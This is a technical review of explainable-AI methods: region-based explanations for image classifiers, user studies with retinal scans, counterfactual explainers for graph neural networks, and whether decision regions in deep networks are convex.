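Researchers now have better ways to hide pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the average colour and also uses ROAD, a test that fills them with more natural-looking values. For partly edited pictures, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends restoring the pixels from the unedited original. Either the average colour or ROAD's values would work for RI's four networks.

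### A test with 20 people and retinal scans

Lam and colleagues tested whether explanations are useful to people, which masking scores do not measure, with 20 participants who knew nothing about retinal disease. They read a tutorial for up to ten minutes and then judged whether each of 50 scans was normal or showed a disease called DME. A "definite" answer for either option earned 2 points if correct and lost 2 if wrong, a "maybe" earned or lost 1, and "not sure" scored 0.

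In the first round, participants saw each scan and the network's prediction. The network had a test accuracy of 97%, but Lam and colleagues told them it was 80%, to simulate users who distrust a model. In the second round, the same participants judged the same 50 scans in a new random order. This time they could also open RI's similar images and heat maps, and the program counted how often they did. Participants who opened these explanations more often improved more between the rounds.

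The study design does not support Lam and colleagues' conclusion that RI is highly effective in helping people make more accurate diagnoses. Everyone took the test without explanations first, so by the second round they had already practised on all 50 scans. The study had no control group that took the test twice without explanations, which would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

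The link between improvement and use of the explanations is no better evidence, because participants chose how often to open them. Someone who tries harder will probably open more explanations and study the scans more carefully. Someone who did badly in the first round has more room to improve and more reason to look for help.

Participants could also have improved by learning to trust the network. If it was 97% accurate on these scans too, someone who always copied its prediction and answered "definite" would score about 94 out of 100 on average, without learning anything about retinas. The explanations may have persuaded people that the network was more accurate than the stated 80%. That would be a benefit here, because it was more accurate, but it would be harmful with a worse network. Participants could open both similar images and heat maps, so the result does not show which of them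 helped, if either did.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a stronger design. Half of the 64 participants saw example images with heat maps, and the other half saw the same images without them. All had to predict whether a network would recognise the object in a new picture. Performance was generally low even with heat maps.

User studies can also benefit from a control group that sees meaningless explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with the help of a model. Example texts and heat maps over the words both improved their decisions, but so did random heat maps. Some of an explanation's benefit may therefore not come from its content.

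### Do example images help more than heat maps?

The best direct comparison for photographs is by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 lay people pictures, each with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none. The example-based explanation was the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the picture in feature space, which is close to what RI shows. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the network.

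| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heat map of the most prominent object, made without the network | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the three images than with Grad-CAM. In a smaller test, 11 AI experts also did better with the images. Grad-CAM did no better than a map that contained no information about the network. On dog breeds, however, people did significantly worse with the three images than with no explanation, probably because most people cannot tell similar breeds apart, so three similar dogs make a wrong label look plausible. People without medical training may have the same difficulty with retinal scans.

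The researchers also checked whether heat maps that scored well on three automatic measures led to better human decisions, and found only a weak relationship. Those measures compare a map with a box drawn around the object, so the finding does not cover average drop. But it is a reason to doubt that RI's lead in the masking table means its maps would help people more. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists other experiments in which automatic scores did not match usefulness to people.

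*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 more recent studies in which clinicians took part. Of these, 37 used heat maps or similar methods and 11 used examples. In one study, examples raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, which was not a significant further gain. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work did not change their diagnoses.

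The review suggests that examples may be more useful than heat maps, but the evidence is weak. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Their count of example-based methods also includes counterfactuals (altered images that receive a different class), which RI does not produce.

Model errors are especially important for RI, because RI shows people many similar images that the network assigns to the same class. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations often make people rely more on a model's predictions, including its incorrect ones. Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested this kind of risk. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, and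 both used explanations designed specifically to counter blind trust. In another of the six, clinicians followed the model on 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

RI's retinal test could hardly detect this problem, because a network with 97% accuracy would misclassify only one or two of 50 scans. A more informative test would include many scans that the network gets wrong and randomly assign people to see RI's images, RI's heat maps, random images of the predicted class or no explanation.

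## The same selection applied to graph networks

RI needs only a pool of inputs and a piecewise linear head, so it is not limited to photographs. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues use the same selection in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* to explain networks that classify graphs. Their system, RCExplainer, selects regions and then uses them to train a second network that picks out the edges that matter most for a graph's class.

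### Classifying a molecule

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. The graph of formaldehyde has four nodes, one for each atom (a carbon, an oxygen and two hydrogens), and three edges, one for each bond. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2022) uses formaldehyde as an example of a molecule that a network classifies as mutagenic (causing genetic mutations). Replacing one hydrogen with an oxygen and a hydrogen gives formic acid, which is not mutagenic.

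A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a short list of numbers for each atom. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which each layer updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours. After one layer, the carbon's numbers reflect the oxygen and both hydrogens. After two, each hydrogen's numbers also reflect the oxygen, which is two bonds away. The network then combines all the nodes' numbers, for example by adding them, into a single list called the graph embedding, which the head turns into class scores.

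RCExplainer uses the graph embedding where RI uses the feature map. It samples 50 linear boundaries per class in the embedding space, using RI's sampling rule.

### One region after another

RI starts from an image x and keeps x's side of every boundary, while RCExplainer starts from a class. The boundaries it selects divide the embedding space into convex cells, and it keeps the cell with the most training graphs of that class. It then removes those graphs and searches again with the rest, until it has covered every graph in the class. Repeating this for each class gives a summary of the whole classifier.

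Suppose the network classifies 20 training molecules as mutagenic and 10 as harmless. The sample contains three boundaries, and the signs show which side of each boundary a molecule is on.

| Molecules | Network's class | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | mutagenic | + | + | + |
| 5 | mutagenic | − | + | + |
| 2 | mutagenic | − | − | + |
| 1 | mutagenic | + | − | − |
| 6 | harmless | + | − | + |
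| 4 | harmless | − | + | − |

The largest region without harmless molecules lies on the plus side of h2 and h3 and holds 17 mutagenic ones. The three remaining mutagenic molecules share only the minus side of h2, which also contains six harmless molecules, so no pure region can hold all three. The next region covers two of them and the last covers one. Later regions tend to be small because the selection takes large, easily separated groups first, and the remaining graphs are scattered among those of other classes.

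Removing covered graphs also hides the full size of later regions. The region on the minus side of both h1 and h2 contains only the two leftover molecules. The region on the minus side of h1 and the plus side of h3 contains those two and five that the first region selected had already covered. Both score two, although the region with seven molecules is more informative about the class. Bajaj and colleagues do not report how many regions RCExplainer finds or how many graphs each one covers, so it is unclear how short its summaries would be.

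Choosing the fullest cell also breaks the proof that RCExplainer's selection is a submodular cost submodular cover problem. The proof assumes that adding a boundary only shrinks the region, but the region can also move to another cell. Suppose a boundary separates ten mutagenic molecules from nine others, also mutagenic. If a new boundary splits the ten in half, RCExplainer switches to the nine and loses only one molecule. But if it has already selected a boundary that splits the nine into five and four, adding the same new boundary loses five. Adding a boundary can therefore lose more molecules when more boundaries are already selected, which submodularity rules out. Starting from one graph and keeping its side of every boundary, as RI does, would repair the proof.

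### Training a network to pick edges

RCExplainer's second network takes the GNN's embeddings of two connected nodes and returns the probability that the edge between them belongs to the explanation. The explanation consists of all edges with a probability above 0.5. During training, RCExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or deleting it, because a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient.

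The training uses the boundaries of the region that contains the graph. For each boundary, ⟨W, u⟩ + b is positive on one side and negative on the other, where u is a graph embedding. Let v be this value for the whole graph, p its value for the picked edges alone, and r its value for the remainder, which is the graph without the picked edges. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, the two main loss terms are

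same-side loss = the mean of σ(−v·p) over all boundaries, and

crossing loss = the smallest σ(v·r) over all boundaries.

The same-side loss is low if the picked edges lie on the graph's side of every boundary. The crossing loss is low if the rest of the graph lies well beyond at least one boundary. Here is an example with two boundaries.

| | Boundary 1 | Boundary 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, v | 2 | 1 | – |
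| Picked edges, p | 1.5 | 0.5 | mean of 0.05 and 0.38, or 0.21 |
| Remainder, r | −1.5 | 0.4 | smaller of 0.05 and 0.60, or 0.05 |

Two further terms favour explanations with few edges and probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The crossing loss is meant to make the explanation counterfactual, so that deleting the picked edges changes the network's prediction. But a graph that leaves its region may still belong to the same class. In the example with 20 molecules, two mutagenic ones lie just beyond h2. Crossing a spurious surface also leaves the prediction unchanged. Since the loss counts only the boundary that is easiest to cross, training may lead to edges whose deletion moves the graph across a boundary without changing its class.

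RCExplainer uses the boundaries and the regions they form only during training. The user sees highlighted edges in one graph, but not its region or the other graphs inside it. RCExplainer could show those graphs as examples, as RI does.

### Fidelity, noise and speed

Bajaj and colleagues tested RCExplainer on three sets of graphs with two classes each: 4,337 molecules labelled as mutagenic or not (Mutagenicity), 4,110 molecules from a cancer screening programme (NCI1), and artificial graphs that contain either a "house" or a ring (BA-2motifs). They measured fidelity as the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the explanation's edges. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, fidelity is 0.40, even though the predicted class stays the same. They compared methods only at equal sparsity, which is the share of edges that remain after the deletion.

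RCExplainer had the highest fidelity on all three datasets at every level of sparsity. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't list the values. CF-GNNExplainer, which also looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, came closest among the other published methods.

To test robustness, the researchers altered some node features and edges without changing the network's prediction, then checked whether each method still ranked the eight edges from its original explanation highest. RCExplainer again did best on all three datasets, though PGExplainer, which also trains a network to pick edges, was about as good on Mutagenicity. The test measures only stability, so a method that always highlighted the same kind of bond could score well without explaining the prediction.

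On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer took about 0.01 seconds per graph, compared with 1.2 seconds for GNNExplainer, 4.6 for CF-GNNExplainer and 77.8 for SubgraphX. Explaining all 4,337 molecules would take about 43 seconds with RCExplainer and 87 minutes with GNNExplainer, which optimises each explanation from scratch. These times do not include training. PGExplainer also took 0.01 seconds, so the speed comes from training one network for all graphs rather than from the regions.

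### Removing the boundaries

The most informative experiment about selected regions compares RCExplainer with RCExp-NoLDB, a version without the linear boundaries. RCExp-NoLDB has the same edge-picking network, but its loss uses the GNN's class probabilities directly, rewarding a high probability of the original class for the picked edges and a low one for the remaining edges. RCExplainer was much more robust to noise on BA-2motifs and NCI1. It also had clearly higher fidelity on all three datasets, even though RCExp-NoLDB trains on almost exactly what fidelity measures.

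Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the boundaries make the explanations more faithful, but the two versions also differ in the shape of their losses. RCExp-NoLDB adds a penalty of η/|log P|, where η is a fixed weight and P is the probability of the original class for the remainder. This penalty is 1.4η for P = 0.5 and about 1,000η for P = 0.999, so a few graphs with very confident predictions could dominate the training. RCExplainer's two main terms never exceed 1 for any graph. RCExp-NoLDB might have done better with a more ordinary penalty, −log(1 − P), which would rise only from 0.7 to 6.9 over the same range.

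The boundaries may also have contained no extra information. If the head is a single linear layer and there are two classes, the score gap is the same linear function everywhere, apart from its sign. All 50 samples then give the same boundary, and each class has a single region containing everything the network assigns to it. RCExplainer and RCExp-NoLDB would then both use the GNN's own scores, in different formulas. Bajaj and colleagues say their GNNs have three graph convolution layers but do not give the number of layers in the head, so this remains possible.

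Two smaller tests in the RCExplainer paper suggest that boundaries can be useful when there are more classes. On a dataset with eight classes of nodes, fidelity improved as the sample grew from 10 to 50 boundaries. With eight classes, even a linear head can have 28 boundaries, one for each pair. The other test used artificial graphs with three classes, in which each graph contained two patterns and each pair of classes shared one. When trained on only the boundary between two classes, RCExplainer highlighted the pattern that those classes did not share. Neither test included RCExp-NoLDB. A better comparison would use a deeper head and apply RCExplainer's own loss formulas to the GNN's actual score gap.

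### What an independent benchmark found

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) tested RCExplainer without the involvement of its designers. For explanations meant to change the prediction, it compared RCExplainer with CF², which also looks for edges sufficient for the prediction, and CLEAR, which generates altered graphs. The table shows the percentage of test graphs for which each method failed to change the class. All the datasets contain molecules except Proteins and IMDB-B, and the IMDB-B graphs link actors who appeared in the same film.

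| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 40 | 90 | 55 |
| Mutagenicity | 40 | 50 | out of memory |
| AIDS | 91 | 98 | 84 |
| Proteins | 96 | 100 | out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 72 | 81 | 96 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 90 | 96 | out of memory |

RCExplainer did best on five of the six datasets and usually deleted only one edge. CLEAR did better on AIDS, but it needed about 165 changes per graph. But RCExplainer still failed on most graphs in four datasets. The original experiments could not show this, because they measured the drop in probability instead of counting changed predictions. Bajaj and colleagues used only one dataset in this table for graph classification, Mutagenicity, and it is one of the two on which RCExplainer failed least.

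The failure rate depends heavily on the GNN. On AIDS it was 91% for the standard network but 10% for one that uses attention to weight a node's neighbours. On ogbg-molhiv it ranged from 20% to 90%. An explainer's score on one network is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

The benchmark partly confirms that RCExplainer is robust. When Kosan and colleagues randomly changed the features of up to half the nodes in Mutagenicity graphs, RCExplainer's explanations hardly changed. But on Mutag, changing 10% of the nodes raised its failure rate from 40% to 100%. Mutag has only 188 graphs, about 19 of them for testing, so these rates are imprecise, but the increase still contradicts any general claim of robustness.

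Many of the altered graphs were also chemically implausible. Molecules are rarely in separate pieces, but only 70 of the Mutagenicity graphs that RCExplainer altered were still in one piece, compared with about 233 expected from the original data. Deleting a bond outside a ring always splits a molecule, so any method that can only delete edges has this problem.

The benchmark does not show whether selected regions help. All its graph classification datasets have two classes, and the GNNs apply a one-layer head to the graph embedding. If that layer is linear, RCExplainer had only one decision boundary to choose from.

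### A few counterfactual graphs that cover many inputs

GCFExplainer, a method by Huang and colleagues, summarises a classifier with examples from the other side of its decision boundary. It takes all the graphs in an undesired class, such as mutagenic molecules, and looks for a few graphs in the desired class that are close to as many of the undesired graphs as possible.

The method measures the distance between two graphs as the smallest number of edits that turn one into the other, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both. An edit adds or deletes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label. Relabelling a hydrogen in formaldehyde as oxygen, then adding a hydrogen atom and a bond, gives formic acid in three edits. The two molecules have nine atoms and seven bonds between them, so the distance is 3/16, or about 0.19.

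Let d(G, C) be this distance, 𝔾 the set of undesired graphs and ℂ the set of selected counterfactuals. The problem is to

maximise the share of graphs G in 𝔾 with d(G, C) ≤ θ for at least one C in ℂ, subject to |ℂ| = k.

In the main experiment, θ is 0.1 and k is 10. At this θ, formic acid would be too far from formaldehyde to cover it. For two molecules with 30 atoms and 31 bonds each, one can cover the other if they are at most 12 edits apart.

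GCFExplainer cannot list every possible graph, so it takes a random walk of 50,000 steps, changing one node, edge or label at a time. The walk favours graphs that probably belong to the desired class, cover many inputs and have been visited often. Occasionally it jumps back to an input graph, preferably one with few counterfactuals so far. GCFExplainer keeps the most visited counterfactuals as candidates, then repeatedly selects the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

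This last step is the standard coverage problem with a fixed number of items to pick. Unlike in RI, greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the coverage of the best selection from the candidates. If the walk misses a good counterfactual, it is not among the candidates and greedy selection cannot pick it.

The table shows the percentage of undesired graphs that ten counterfactuals covered. For RCExplainer, Huang and colleagues took the altered graphs it produced for individual inputs and selected ten with the same greedy step.

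| Dataset | Ten real graphs from the desired class | Ten from RCExplainer | Ten from GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 27.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0 | 32.0 | 37.1 |
| AIDS | 0.4 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| Proteins | 8.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 |

Huang and colleagues report that GCFExplainer's coverage is 46.9% higher than RCExplainer's, averaging the relative gains on the four datasets. The absolute gains range from 2 to 13 percentage points. The comparison also favours GCFExplainer because Bajaj and colleagues designed RCExplainer to explain one graph at a time. GCFExplainer's ten graphs still leave at least 63% of the inputs uncovered on every dataset, so they describe only part of the classifier's behaviour. On three datasets, ten real graphs did about as well as RCExplainer's altered ones.

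One example from the AIDS data shows what a shared counterfactual can add. The network classified four similar molecules as inactive against HIV, and the older methods' counterfactuals deleted different bonds from each. GCFExplainer found a single molecule, within four edits of all four, that the network classified as active. It contained an aldehyde group where the originals had ketones or ethers. Huang and colleagues note that some aldehydes inhibit an HIV enzyme. This makes the network's behaviour plausible but does not show that the suggested molecule would work as a drug.

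### From shared graphs to shared changes

A single counterfactual graph may require a different change for each molecule it covers. *COMRECGC* (Fournier and Medya, 2025) therefore looks for changes that many graphs share, such as removing a nitro group (NO2) from mutagenic molecules. It represents each change as the vector from a graph's embedding to its counterfactual's embedding, and groups vectors that are nearly the same. A greedy algorithm then selects the changes that together work for the most graphs.

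Ten shared changes covered 26.1% of the undesired graphs in NCI1, 39.4% in Mutagenicity and 15.2% in AIDS, about the same as GCFExplainer's ten graphs. On Proteins they covered much more than GCFExplainer, 18.0% against 10.9%, but a looser limit may explain this. Fournier and Medya say they set θ to 0.15 for Proteins, while GCFExplainer's figure matches the one Huang and colleagues obtained with θ at 0.1.

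With 100 changes, Fournier and Medya's method covered 35% to 52% of the graphs, compared with 14% to 33% for changes extracted from GCFExplainer's candidates. They acknowledge that this lead is unsurprising, since only their method was designed for the task. They do not check whether the altered molecules could exist.

All these methods explain a network after it has been trained. *GNNX-BENCH* suggests training the network and its explainer together, which might make the explanations more stable. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach with GCSGNN, a GNN that learns both to classify graphs and to produce shared counterfactuals. GCSGNN generates the counterfactuals as points in the network's internal space, which avoids the slow search through individual edits. However, it cannot explain an already trained classifier.

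## Whether a few convex regions can describe current networks

All the published tests of RI on images used VGG-19. Its head can give a class a complicated decision region, so finding a large convex part of that region takes some work. Many later image networks have a much simpler head, which makes the search trivial.

### A head with one linear layer

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical example, data2vec. It is a transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. To classify photographs, it averages the patches' vectors after the last mixing step and passes the result to a single linear layer. Lam and colleagues do not discuss classification heads like this one, but we can derive what RI would do with it.

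Let u be the vector that enters the linear layer. The score of class k is ⟨w_k, u⟩ + c_k, with the same weights w_k and bias c_k for every picture. If class i leads at a sampled image and class j is second, RI's sampling rule gives the surface

⟨w_i − w_j, u⟩ + c_i − c_j = 0.

This surface depends only on the two classes, so C classes have at most C(C − 1)/2 surfaces, however many images RI samples.

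| Classes | Most surfaces RI can find | Surfaces needed to enclose one class, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

Each class also occupies a single convex region. Tětková and colleagues give the standard proof. Along a straight line between two points, every score changes at a constant rate, so if the dog score is the highest at both ends, it is the highest everywhere between them.

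With two classes, there is only one surface to select, as in a graph network with a linear head. The selected region is then the network's whole decision region for dogs, so it agrees with the network on every image, including unseen ones. But we learn only that the network classifies these images as dogs, and RI would return the same region for every dog.

RI's ranking of similar images also becomes much less useful. With one boundary, the distance between two images is the difference between their score gaps. If the dog score leads by 2.8 for both a poodle on a beach and a husky in the snow, their distance is zero, whatever else the network has computed about them.

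The heat maps, however, become more accurate. Many convolutional networks average each channel over all positions just before the linear layer. If we apply RI to the feature map before this averaging, W has the same value at every position in a channel, so averaging W over positions loses no information. Before RI sets negative totals to zero, the map's values add up to the score gap minus the bias, up to a constant factor.

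If there are 1,000 classes, each equally likely to come first or second, a random image gives a surface for a particular class about once in 500 times. A sample of 50 would then contain no surface for that class about 90% of the time, and RI would have to enclose the dogs with surfaces between other classes, which may cut through the dogs' region. A program can instead compute all 999 surfaces between dogs and the other classes directly from the layer's weights. The greedy algorithm then makes no mistakes, because if a cat is still inside the region, RI can add the dog–cat surface, which removes the cat without removing any dogs. The same is true of every other class.

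### Moving to an earlier layer

We could give RI something to select by taking the feature map from an earlier layer and treating everything after it as the head. The head would then contain nonlinear layers, so a class's region could again be non-convex or disconnected.

Even a small network can have thousands of activation regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) counts them for networks with five layers of 64 units, trained on points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. An ordinary classifier had 9,232 regions, and a network trained by self-distillation, which does not use labels, had 3,602. A summary could use far fewer convex regions, because a handful can cover a crescent quite well. But RI would have to find good ones from 50 sampled surfaces, many of which may be spurious.

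An earlier feature map can also be much larger. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture has colour values, whereas the vector that enters the final linear layer has 768. RI could still handle this size, since it needs only one gradient per sampled image, but 50 flat surfaces describe fewer of the possibilities in a space this large.

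A region selected just before the last layer describes only the final comparison of scores, because the network has mostly separated dogs from cats by then. A region at an earlier layer would describe more of the computation, but it would be harder to enclose the class there without including images from other classes.

### Smooth activations and attention

RI's sampling rule relies on the exact linear formulas of ReLU networks. Many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. GELU's graph looks like ReLU's with a rounded corner, but its slope changes continuously, so no linear formula holds exactly over any interval.

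Suppose a feature map has a single number t, and the gap between the dog and cat scores is ReLU(t) − 1 in one network and GELU(t) − 1 in another. The boundary is at t = 1 in the first network and at about t = 1.14 in the second.

| Sampled point | Boundary from the rule, ReLU | Boundary from the rule, GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | none | 8.2 |
| −1 | none | −14.9 |

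(In this example the gap is negative on the cats' side. RI would reverse its sign there, which does not move the surface.)

With ReLU, the rule either finds the right boundary or returns nothing, although in larger networks it can also return spurious surfaces. With GELU, it always returns a surface. The error is small for points sampled near the boundary, but the surfaces returned from −0.5 and −1 are far from the boundary, and the one in the last row is on the wrong side of the sampled point.

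The rule is one step of Newton's method, which follows the slope of a curve to guess where the curve reaches zero. Repeating the step can reduce the error. From t = 2, the first step gives 1.12 and the second gives 1.144, which is correct to three decimal places. From t = −1, the first step lands where the curve is almost flat, and the method fails. Binary search between a dog example and a cat example would be safer. But even if we start from an exact boundary point, a flat surface touches a curved boundary at that point and gradually moves away from it.

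Attention, the step in which a transformer mixes its patches, causes the same difficulty. It averages the patches' vectors using weights that depend on the vectors themselves. If two patches hold the numbers a and 0, and attention weights them in proportion to e^a and 1, the average is a·e^a/(e^a + 1). This is 1.76 for a = 2 and 3.93 for a = 4, so doubling a more than doubles the average. The graph of the average against a has no straight segments.

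This doesn't matter if RI starts just before a final linear layer, because all the nonlinear steps come earlier. RI is exact there, but it has nothing to select. If it starts at any earlier point in a transformer of this kind, it is only approximate.

### Measuring convexity inside a network

The further an earlier layer's decision regions are from convex, the worse a few convex regions would fit them. Tětková and colleagues measured how convex these regions are in five networks that were first trained without class labels. They determined each network's predictions in two ways, by training only a final linear layer and by fine-tuning, which also retrains the earlier layers. Their paper later appeared in *Nature Communications*, as Jensen (2025) reports in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the Technical University of Denmark. The figures that follow come from the 2023 preprint.

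| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, only final layer trained | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 47% | 84% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet-V2 | 4 | 72% | 77% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85% | 94% |

For the first of their two scores, Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their representations at some layer, and passed these points through the rest of the network. A pair scores 80% if eight of the ten points get the same class as the ends, and a convex region scores 100%.

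Graph convexity allows for data that lie on a curved surface within the space. Tětková and colleagues linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between pairs of inputs of the same class. A pair's score is the share of intermediate inputs on the path that belong to that class. A directly linked pair scores 100%, and a pair with no path between them scores zero. With randomly assigned classes, the score is roughly one divided by the number of classes, or about 12% for the blood cells.

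Both scores were well above what random classes would give, and they generally rose with fine-tuning. In the network for wrist movements, when only the final linear layer was trained, Euclidean convexity rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to 100% at the last. The theorem about linear layers guarantees the 100%, so only the earlier layers provide evidence.

Graph convexity has no such guarantee. For blood cells, it levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. A class can lie in one convex region while its members form separate clusters there, with inputs from other classes on the shortest paths between them. Tětková and colleagues suspect this happens in the wrist-movement network. Knowing about the clusters would help in writing a summary, since each could supply its own examples, but RI at the last layer would put them all in one region.

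An average score does not determine how many convex pieces a region needs. Suppose a class consists of two equally large convex pieces. Half of all random pairs then lie in the same piece and score 100%. If the other pairs score 60%, the average is only 80%, even though two pieces describe the class perfectly. A single region with thousands of small dents could have the same average but need many more pieces.

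Tětková and colleagues also suggest reasons to expect convexity, including the softmax function inside attention, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax does not guarantee convex decision regions at earlier layers, because both the weights and the vectors they combine change with the input. The researchers found that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning tended to be classified more accurately afterwards. They call this association strong, but the correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, which means the two measures explain about 5% and 6% of the variation in accuracy, respectively.

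Convex regions might also be easier for people to understand. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts are convex regions in a mental space. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, report that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the networks match human behaviour. This gives some reason to look for convex groups, but the study did not test whether examples from them help people understand a classifier.

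### Filling loops in pixel space

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) studied whether decision regions are connected in the space of pictures themselves. According to the summary in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026), pairs of pictures with the same predicted class could often be joined by a nearly straight path that stayed within the class.

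A connected region may still have a hole, like a ring. To test for holes, Swaminathan and Akgün took four pictures of one predicted class, joined them in a loop of paths within the class, and tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stays in the class. They began with a simple blend of the four pictures and checked the network's class at a grid of points on it. If any point had a different class, they divided the surface into four patches, moved any new interior corner that had the wrong class back into the right one, and checked again. They accepted a patch if all its grid points had the right class, or once its corners had the right class and differed by no more than half a brightness level per pixel, on a scale of 256 levels.

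They tested 1,000 loops, one per class, on each of six ImageNet networks and managed to fill all 6,000.

| Network | Loops filled | Filled without subdivision | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
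| Swin-T | 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The method can fail, which makes the result more informative. In an artificial region with a known hole, it could not fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level. It missed holes half that size or smaller. Swaminathan and Akgün also compared networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with untrained ones. They filled 2,000 of 2,000 loops in the trained networks and 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. An untrained network gives almost every picture the same class, so they first subtracted each class's average score. This creates a different classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

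Testing a sample of loops cannot prove that a whole region has no holes, and Swaminathan and Akgün checked each surface only at separate points. A region without holes can still be non-convex. A crescent, for example, has no holes, but the straight line between its tips passes outside it.

The experiment is direct evidence against convexity in pixel space. Every point on the first surface is a weighted average of the four pictures, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A convex region contains all such averages, so a single point with a different class proves that the region is not convex. At least one such point appeared for 58.5% of the classes in Swin-T and 93.5% in DenseNet-121. The remaining classes may not be convex either, since other pictures could have failed. For about one class in five, reordering the same four pictures changed whether the first surface passed.

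All six standard designs end in a single linear layer, so a class can occupy a convex region just before that layer. The same class can still be non-convex in pixel space, because the earlier layers change the region's shape.

### How many convex pieces a summary needs

Finitely many convex pieces can approximate any closed and bounded region of the plane. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) shows this by using a classical theorem to cover the region with discs that extend beyond it by as little as one likes. The same argument works in higher dimensions, but the number of pieces can become enormous. Cutting a square into smaller squares with a tenth of its side length produces 100 pieces, while cutting a 768-dimensional cube in the same way produces 10^768.

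The loop experiment gives a lower limit on the number of convex pieces a class needs in pixel space. If two convex pieces that contain no other class cover all the pictures of a class, four pictures drawn at random will all lie in the same piece at least one time in eight (12.5%), and the first surface must pass whenever they do. With three pieces, the figure is at least one in 27 (3.7%). DenseNet-121 passed only 6.5% of the time, so some of its classes probably need more than two pieces. Swin-T's result is compatible with two pieces per class. This assumes that the four pictures behave like a random draw, but Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four that qualified. The true number of pieces could be far higher, but even a failure rate of 93.5% does not by itself rule out a short summary.

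A similar calculation works for feature maps at any layer. If m pure convex pieces cover a class, two random members fall in the same piece with probability at least 1/m, and when they do, the line between them stays in the class. If only one line in 20 stayed in the class, the class would need at least 20 pieces. Tětková and colleagues computed the classes along such lines, but they report the average share of points inside the class. This gives a much weaker limit on the number of pieces than the share of lines that stay entirely inside the class.

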